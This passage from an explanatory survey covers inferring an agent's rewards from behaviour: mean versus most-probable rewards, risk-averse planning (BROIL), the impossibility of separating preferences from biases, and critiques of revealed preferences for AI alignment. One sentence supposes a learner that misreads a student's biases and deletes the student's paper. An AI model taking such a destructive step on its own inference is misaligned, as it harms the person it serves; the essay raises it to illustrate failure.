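The problem also goes away once the learner knows the agent's policy exactly. The rewards that make a policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and an average of such rewards satisfies them too. Likewise, an average of rewards that fit a softmax policy also fits that policy. The mean goes wrong in the chain because the learner has few observations and allows for mistakes, so the learner still gives some probability to rewards that don't fit the policy.

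Choi and Kim's experiments on grids support both sides. They ran both methods on four of the problems. With a uniform prior, the mean gave more accurate weights in all four, as its advocates would expect. But the most probable reward gave better policies in three of them:

| Grid and number of features | Error in weights, mean | Error in weights, most probable | Loss in value, mean | Loss in value, most probable |
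|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 features | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 features | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 features | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 features | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

With the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward was slightly more accurate than the mean in all four, and its policies lost less. Some of the mean's errors may come from the random walk used to estimate it.

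### Planning with the mean reward

For an apprentice, there is a stronger argument for the mean. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, V^π(s, R) = w(s, π)·R, where the weights are the expected discounted visits to each state. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π)·E[R] = V^π(s, E[R])

A policy's expected value is its value under the mean reward, so a policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state. The best achievable value, V*(s, R), depends on the true reward but not on the learner's policy. The same policy therefore minimises the expected loss from every state, and the sum of these losses.

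In the exit example, suppose the learner has the uniform prior from −1 to 1 and knows that the difference is 0.5. An apprentice can leave immediately, which is worth 0, or stay in B forever, which is worth 10 times B's reward. The mean reward in B is 0.25, so staying is worth 2.5 on average and the apprentice should stay.

Ramachandran and Amir claim more than this. Their theorem covers every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses from different states that includes the sum (p = 1) and the largest single loss (p = ∞). Their proof supports only the sum, and the claim fails for the largest loss. Suppose there are two starting rooms, with doors a and b in the first and doors c and d in the second. The learner considers two reward functions equally likely:

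| | Door a | Door b | Door c | Door d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under R₁ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Value under R₂ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Planning with the mean reward selects doors a and c. This policy loses 2 in the first room if R₁ is true and 2 in the second if R₂ is true, so its largest loss is always 2. Choosing b and c instead loses nothing under R₁, but 3 in the first room and 2 in the second under R₂. Its largest loss is better, at 1.5 on average, but its total loss averages 2.5, which is worse than the first policy's 2, as the proof requires. The paper's experiments measured total loss, so the error doesn't affect them.

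When only expected value counts and the apprentice must decide now, it needs only the mean of the posterior. The rest of the posterior matters if the apprentice can learn more before deciding. If it could first see the agent decide at an exit, it would stay when B's reward was positive and leave when it was negative. That would be worth 3.33 on average instead of 2.5, so the apprentice should be willing to give up as much as 0.83 to see the agent's decision.

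### Averaging over every explanation

Lazzati and Metelli use the same linearity to plan for a new environment, including one with limits on where the learner may go. They replace the uniform prior with one that makes every deterministic policy equally probable, which gives the mean reward a very simple form.

Their prior uses the earlier formula for the feasible set, which builds each reward from a function V of the state and a loss C for each mistake. They limit V and C rather than the rewards themselves. Each V(s) lies in an interval centred on zero, whose width they adjust to make the policies equally probable, and each C(s, a) lies between zero and a fixed maximum. When they average over all the rewards that fit an optimal agent, the terms in V cancel out and every mistake has the same average loss. After rescaling, the average reward, or centroid, is 1 for the action that the agent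 took in each state it visited and 0 for every other action there. For a softmax agent, the centroid is log π(a | s).

So averaging evenly over all the explanations gives the reward for following the observed policy, which transfers no better than the policy does. Lazzati and Metelli show this in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where a demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They reversed the effects of the arrow actions, so that "right" moved the learner left, and planned with the centroid. The resulting policy repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as possible in the squares the demonstrator had visited. It closely resembled a policy designed to mimic how often the demonstrator took each action in each square.

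Fu and colleagues had already considered log π(a | s) as a reward. They found that it could fail in new environments, so they added assumptions to narrow the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli respond that this reward minimises the average loss when no such assumptions are available. That average depends on their prior, which changes with the environment in which the learner watched the agent, although a belief about what an agent wants shouldn't depend on that environment. They acknowledge that this may seem odd, and describe the prior as a mathematical tool rather than a claim about where rewards come from.

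The centroid also can't be used to decide whether to leave B, because rescaling changes the value of staying. Before rescaling, the average reward for staying in B is 0, so staying and leaving are worth the same. After rescaling, the average reward is 1, so staying is worth 10.

The centroid is easy to estimate for an optimal agent, because the learner only needs to see each state the agent visits. If there are 20 such states and the rarest appears in a tenth of the trajectories, 60 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence, by Lazzati and Metelli's bound. For a softmax agent, the learner has to estimate action probabilities. With four actions, each taken at least 5% of the time, and a tolerated error of 0.1, the corresponding bound is about 25 million trajectories.

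### How cautious should an apprentice be?

Staying in B is worth 2.5 on average, but −5 if B's reward is as low as −0.5. A learner that wants to avoid the worst outcome will leave. However, "worst" can mean several things, and they don't all favour the same choice:

| What the learner tries to maximise or minimise | Staying in B | Leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 2.5 | 0 | Stay |
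| Lowest possible value | −5 | 0 | Leave |
| Largest possible loss compared with the best policy | 5 | 10 | Stay |
| Lowest possible value compared with the demonstrator's | 0 | −10 | Stay |

The learner could lose 10 by leaving, because B's reward might be 1. Under the third rule, it can do better still by staying with probability 2/3, which limits its average loss to 3.33 whatever the true reward is. The last rule favours staying because the demonstrator stayed, but that is poor evidence here, since the demonstrator could not leave.

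Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot that comes across an unfamiliar pattern on the floor needn't worry much. They criticise methods that plan only for the worst case, such as the one in *Inverse Reward Design*, which could make a robot avoid a new patch of red flooring altogether in case it is lava. Their own method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

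λ × E[value] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[value]

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases, which are the worst 5% of the posterior when α = 0.95. Setting λ to 1 gives the policy for the mean reward, and setting it to 0 gives the policy for the worst cases alone. In the exit example, staying has an average value of −4.6 over the worst 5% of cases, so the learner stays if λ is above 0.65 and leaves if it is below.

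A computer can find the best policy efficiently because CVaR has a convenient form:

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) )

Here σ is a threshold, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/(1 − α). The value of a policy is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so the problem becomes a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Maximising the 5% threshold, known as the value at risk, is computationally hard in general and doesn't account for how bad the cases below it are.

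Their first experiment used only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory has to decide when to replace parts in machines that pass through four stages of ageing. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but may cause great damage, especially in an old machine. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and considered the worst 1% of them. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it replaced them some of the time in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. With intermediate values of λ, the learner could give up a little average value for a much better result in the worst cases.

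In the second experiment, the learner saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator reached the goal through white cells, but never visited the top right of the grid, where the shortest way to the goal led through red. The learner could infer that red was probably worse than white, but not by how much. With λ = 1, it took the shortcut. With λ = 0, it avoided red completely if it measured its value relative to the demonstrator's. If it measured only its own value, it still went through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer cells.

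Both versions outperformed maximum-entropy IRL and a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game, on average and in the worst cases. The two older methods reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals, which produced erratic routes that sometimes led away from the goal or took a long time to reach it. The grid was built to show what happens when a demonstration leaves something out, so the result doesn't show how often such omissions matter in practice.

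A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), explains why a cautious learner can still outperform its demonstrator. The learner can visit states more often than the demonstrator did where the posterior leaves little doubt that they are good, and less often where it leaves little doubt that they are bad. Where the posterior is uncertain, the learner can imitate the demonstrator and do about as well as the demonstrator whatever the reward turns out to be.

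When the data can't determine the reward, though, the worst cases come from the prior. Widening the uniform prior in the exit example from ±1 to ±10 leaves the average value of staying at 2.5, so a learner that only maximises the average makes the same choice. But the average over the worst 5% of cases falls from −4.6 to −90, and a learner that also weighs these cases now leaves unless λ is above 0.97. Someone who widened the range only to be cautious could therefore change the learner's decision without any new evidence about the agent.

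*Estimation Under Ambiguity* proposes a way to check for this in economic models. It considers a class of priors close to a chosen one and selects the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. For instance, once the apprentice knows that the difference is 0.5, it could give a weight of 1 − q to the uniform distribution from −0.5 to 1 and let the remaining weight, q, fall anywhere in that range. Staying is then worth at least 2.5(1 − q) − 5q on average. This is positive if q is below 1/3, in which case the apprentice can stay in B without settling the rest of its prior.

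## What if we do not know how the agent's choices relate to its preferences?

In every example so far, the learner had a behavioural model, meaning some idea of how the agent's preferences lead to its actions. Sometimes it knew how reliably the agent chooses, and sometimes it had a prior over the agent's competence. Without such a model, the learner has to infer both the preferences and how they lead to actions from the same behaviour.

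Armstrong and Mindermann (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017) prove that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's preferences from the way it acts on them. They represent the agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To set practical difficulties aside, they assume the learner knows the environment and the agent's complete policy.

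### Five explanations of the same behaviour

In the two rooms, at least five pairs explain why the agent goes to B and stays there:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the policy with the highest total | 0 in A, 1 in B | It likes B and acts sensibly |
| Chooses the policy with the lowest total | 0 in A, −1 in B | It dislikes B and does the worst it can |
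| Ignores the reward and always goes to B | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, otherwise 0 | It likes pressing those buttons |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, otherwise 0 | It dislikes those buttons but presses them |

Every reward function R belongs to some compatible pair, because we can combine it with the planner p that returns π for every reward function.

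This means an apprentice risks a large loss whatever policy it chooses. Suppose each room's reward could be anything from −1 to 1, and the apprentice starts in A. If it goes to B and the rewards are really 1 in A and −1 in B, it gets −8 instead of 10, a loss of 18. Staying in A loses 18 if the rewards are the other way round. Tossing a coin once to decide limits the expected loss to 9, and no policy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for every policy there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

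Watching the agent in more environments helped with the earlier kinds of ambiguity, but it doesn't reliably help here. It would rule out some of the explanations in the table. For example, if the two buttons swapped effects, an agent that simply liked pressing "move" in A would now stay there. But an agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R behave identically in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

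An agent that always does the worst it can seems a far-fetched explanation, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy π, so a short extra instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for π.
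2. Another short instruction turns π into a planner that always returns π. Attach a reward of zero to it.
3. The new pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest one, where c covers the extra instructions. The same holds for the two pairs in which the agent likes or dislikes pressing certain buttons.
4. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Reversing the signs takes a short instruction, and so does reversing them back, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

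The argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed to encode the intended pair as "0", that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely, but the requirement is mild, and ordinary programming languages seem to meet it.

A small difference in length can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. But there is no reason to expect the shorter pair to be the right one. "Maximise" and "minimise" take about the same number of bits, and which is shorter depends on details of the language that have nothing to do with the agent.

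The first three steps show that some absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but not that the intended pair is more complex. In the two-room example it isn't more complex, because "maximise, with 0 in A and 1 in B" is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much more complex for real people, but they offer this as a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, in which thinking about an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

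But a complete record of behaviour already contains those effects. The missing information is which parts of the behaviour come from bias and which from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements about this vary between cultures, among people in the same culture, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. Describing the dividing line therefore plausibly takes many bits. Their other argument, that thousands of years of work on rationality have produced no simple rule, is weaker, and they acknowledge that it isn't a proof. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

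In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. The learner can't compute this without P(p), a prior over planners. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's prior on competence supplies one. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, such a prior has to include "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely, which the learner can't get from behaviour and simplicity alone. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

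### Christiano's "easy" problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a plan for controlling AI systems in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to them. He likes that researchers can start on this at once, with systems that help people in small ways.

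To find out what would remain difficult, he imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. This learner could predict exactly what a person would do in any situation, but it would still have to decide which actions were mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't settle that, because a model in which an action is a mistake may predict it just as well as one in which the action reflects a preference.

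An apprentice that only imitates a person doesn't need to know how the person's choices relate to their preferences, but one that tries to do better than the person does. For example, a program that perfectly predicts a mediocre chess player's moves can play mediocre chess. To play better on the player's behalf, it must also assume that the player wants to win.

### Assuming particular biases

People do make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build some of these assumptions into a learner. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that treats all mistakes as random would infer that this person wants to smoke, because random mistakes would not recur every day.

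Their main example of a bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 in 30 days is worth $100/31 ≈ $3.23 now, and $110 in 31 days is worth $110/32 ≈ $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110, still a day away, is worth only $110/2 = $55, so the agent takes the $100. A constant discount factor never produces such a reversal.

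A "naive" agent doesn't foresee its own reversals, while a "sophisticated" one does. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. The learner starts with a prior over preferences, beliefs, type of agent, strength of discounting and amount of random error, and infers them all together. From Alice's walk, it infers either that she chooses very erratically, or that she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

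Evans and colleagues then compared the learner with human judges. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by the long route. The learner put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the 50 judges also thought it did. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Because the agents were imaginary, the experiment shows that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is right.

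A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a rational agent moves away from a hole for safety, whichever of the two rewards beyond it is larger. An overly optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals its preference. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a different limitation, in which the agent plans a little, acts and then plans again. This model lets a learner infer the agent's goal even from a plan that fails.

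### Beliefs are as hidden as preferences

An agent that walks to a closed noodle shop may not know that it is closed, or may have gone for some other reason. The walk suggests that the agent likes noodles if it thought the shop was open, but not if it knew the shop was closed.

For example, suppose the walk has a reward of −1. An optimal agent goes if the value it places on the meal, times the probability it assigns to the shop being open, is more than 1. An agent that values the meal at 10 and thinks there is a 20% chance that the shop is open will go, and so will one that values the meal at 2.5 and thinks the chance is 80%. The product is 2 in both cases, so the two agents will make the same choice even if the reward for the walk changes.

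Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's without telling them what the agent knew. Many mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The learner and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk. Temptation ranked below preferences and false beliefs, because it explains such a walk only if the values of the café and the doughnuts are in a narrow range.

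Rawat and Rust describe the task of structural econometrics in the same terms, as working back from choices to the discount factor, the reward and the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions. Economists often simplify the task by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which can be estimated from what actually happens. This works well where people have had time to learn the real probabilities, but in the noodle shop example, a learner that made this assumption would infer that the agent likes walking to closed shops.

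We can distinguish an agent's beliefs from its preferences by observing how it responds to new information. If someone puts up a "closed" sign that the agent can see from its front door, and the agent then stays at home, it probably wanted noodles. This inference also assumes that the agent reads signs and believes them.

When the learner knows what the agent believes, uncertainty can make preferences easier to identify. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single yes-or-no decisions, in which preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For instance, a doctor who treats patients whenever their chance of being ill is above 20% counts a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The learner can't infer this trade-off if every patient is either obviously ill or obviously well, because it only affects the doctor's decisions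 in borderline cases. The paper shows that the learner can infer it from such cases even if the doctor's decisions aren't optimal.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student is a hyperbolic discounter might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

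They therefore train a neural network to act as the planner. To get around the impossibility result, they assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That still doesn't rule out an agent that minimises the opposite reward, so they add one of two further assumptions. In one version, they assume that the demonstrator's reward is known in some tasks, and train the planner on those. In the other, they assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They first train the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

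They tested this on small mazes with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six chose without random error: an optimal agent, a short-sighted one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and two that misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. The other six were softmax versions of these. The figures show how much of the maximum reward the learner could obtain by planning with the reward it had inferred:

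| Learner's planner | Average over all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Softmax demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to be softmax | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network trained to be optimal, then adjusted | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network adjusted without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
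| Exact calculation for an optimal agent | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

The fifth row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without some assumption about rationality, the learner found almost nothing of value, even with 8,000 demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases is "dwarfed" by the errors that come from using a neural network as a planner. This is true for the demonstrators without random error, where the exact calculation always did best. But the exact calculation failed badly on several of the softmax demonstrators, and the learned planners did better over all twelve demonstrators together. Shah and colleagues also assume that people have the same biases in different tasks, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, and they didn't test the method on real people.

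### Asking people

Asking the agent what it wants does not avoid this problem, because its answers are also behaviour and so part of its policy. A contrary agent might say "I like B" because it does not like B. A learner can use the answers only if it assumes that people usually know what they want and tell the truth, which is a much more natural assumption than most assumptions about planners.

Reports can then be very informative. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model product descriptions and a user's past reviews, and had it predict the user's choices. On data from Amazon and Goodreads, it did about as well as a standard recommendation method trained on around a million recorded interactions. A click records what someone chose but not why, while a review mentions qualities that many products share. Combining both kinds of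 data gave better predictions than either alone. Still, the study tested only how well the model predicted choices, so it can't show whether those choices were good.

Ellis and Huang (2026) argue that even an AI agent with no preferences of its own may fail to serve someone, because that person can't fully describe what they want.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

Every behavioural model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward, and give exact conditions for when this holds for the standard models. As with ambiguity, whether an error is harmless depends on what the learner will do with the reward.

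If the learner misjudges how reliably the agent picks its best action, the error is usually harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The learner can even be wrong to assume softmax choice. Suppose it uses Ramachandran and Amir's softmax model, in which the best action is always the most frequent, but the agent actually picks the best action 60% of the time, however much is at stake. The learner will misjudge how strong the agent's preferences are, but it will still identify the best action in every state.

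Assuming the wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose a softmax agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers B to A by 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89. If rewards depend only on the state, the learner infers a difference of 1.01, which is nearly right. If rewards can also depend on the action, the learner can't distinguish this reward from the same reward shaped by a potential of 1,000 in B. That shaping uses a factor of 0.89, so it doesn't cancel for an agent that discounts by 0.9. It leaves a penalty of 10 for each step that ends in B, so the real agent's best policy under the shaped reward would be to go to A.

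This follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem about new environments, because the agent's real situation is in effect a new environment for a learner with the wrong discount factor. The same applies to wrong transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the next state.

The example needs rewards of almost 1,000. If no reward can be larger than 10, the error in the discount factor leaves a penalty of only about 0.1, and B remains the better choice. But delays can magnify a small error even when the rewards have a simple form. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward in 50 steps. The later reward must be 194 if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 13 if it is 0.95.

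Mistakes about the environment can be just as misleading. Suppose each step in A gives the agent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a prize worth 1,000, but the learner thinks the prize is impossible. The agent stays in A for the prize, and the learner concludes that the agent likes the room. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options the agent has can be catastrophic. For example, if someone eats doughnuts because the café is full, a learner that assumes the café had space may wrongly conclude that they prefer doughnuts.

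In simulations by Chan and colleagues, the errors in the inferred reward shrank as the models of the agent's behaviour improved.

### Are people's choices enough for AI alignment?

Gans and Holden (2026) pose this question in economists' terms in *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from someone's choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption an often acceptable approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

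An observer can learn a lot from choices by assuming a rule that links them to preferences. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) asks whether an AI agent to which people delegate decisions acts on their preferences or on different ones. If choices follow Luce's rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its weight, an observer can nearly always work out from choices how similar the two sets of preferences are. This is useful for checking an AI agent, but it assumes that the behavioural model is correct.

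The strongest opposing view is that preferences are the wrong target, however well a learner can infer them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a single utility scale may not be able to represent people's values, because some values can't be traded off against each other. It also argues that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. For example, the theory gives a learner that has perfectly inferred a bully's preferences no reason not to act on them.

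The first of these objections has experimental support. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Rigotti describes an experiment that let people report that they couldn't rank two options. About 40% did so at least once, though this was rare for any single choice. When people were forced to choose, they answered less consistently and reversed their preferences more often. A learner that saw only the forced choices might mistake the lack of a settled preference for carelessness.

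*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of how language models are trained. Even methods without a separate reward model learn from data sets of people's preferences between answers. The paper criticises current methods for treating these preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A system could then refuse to help a bully without working out what the bully really wants. But the people negotiating the standards will argue partly from their own preferences, and a good assistant still has to work out what the people it serves want. If the student who missed the deadline asks for help with the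 next paper, the assistant has to judge whether the student wants to start earlier or to write less.
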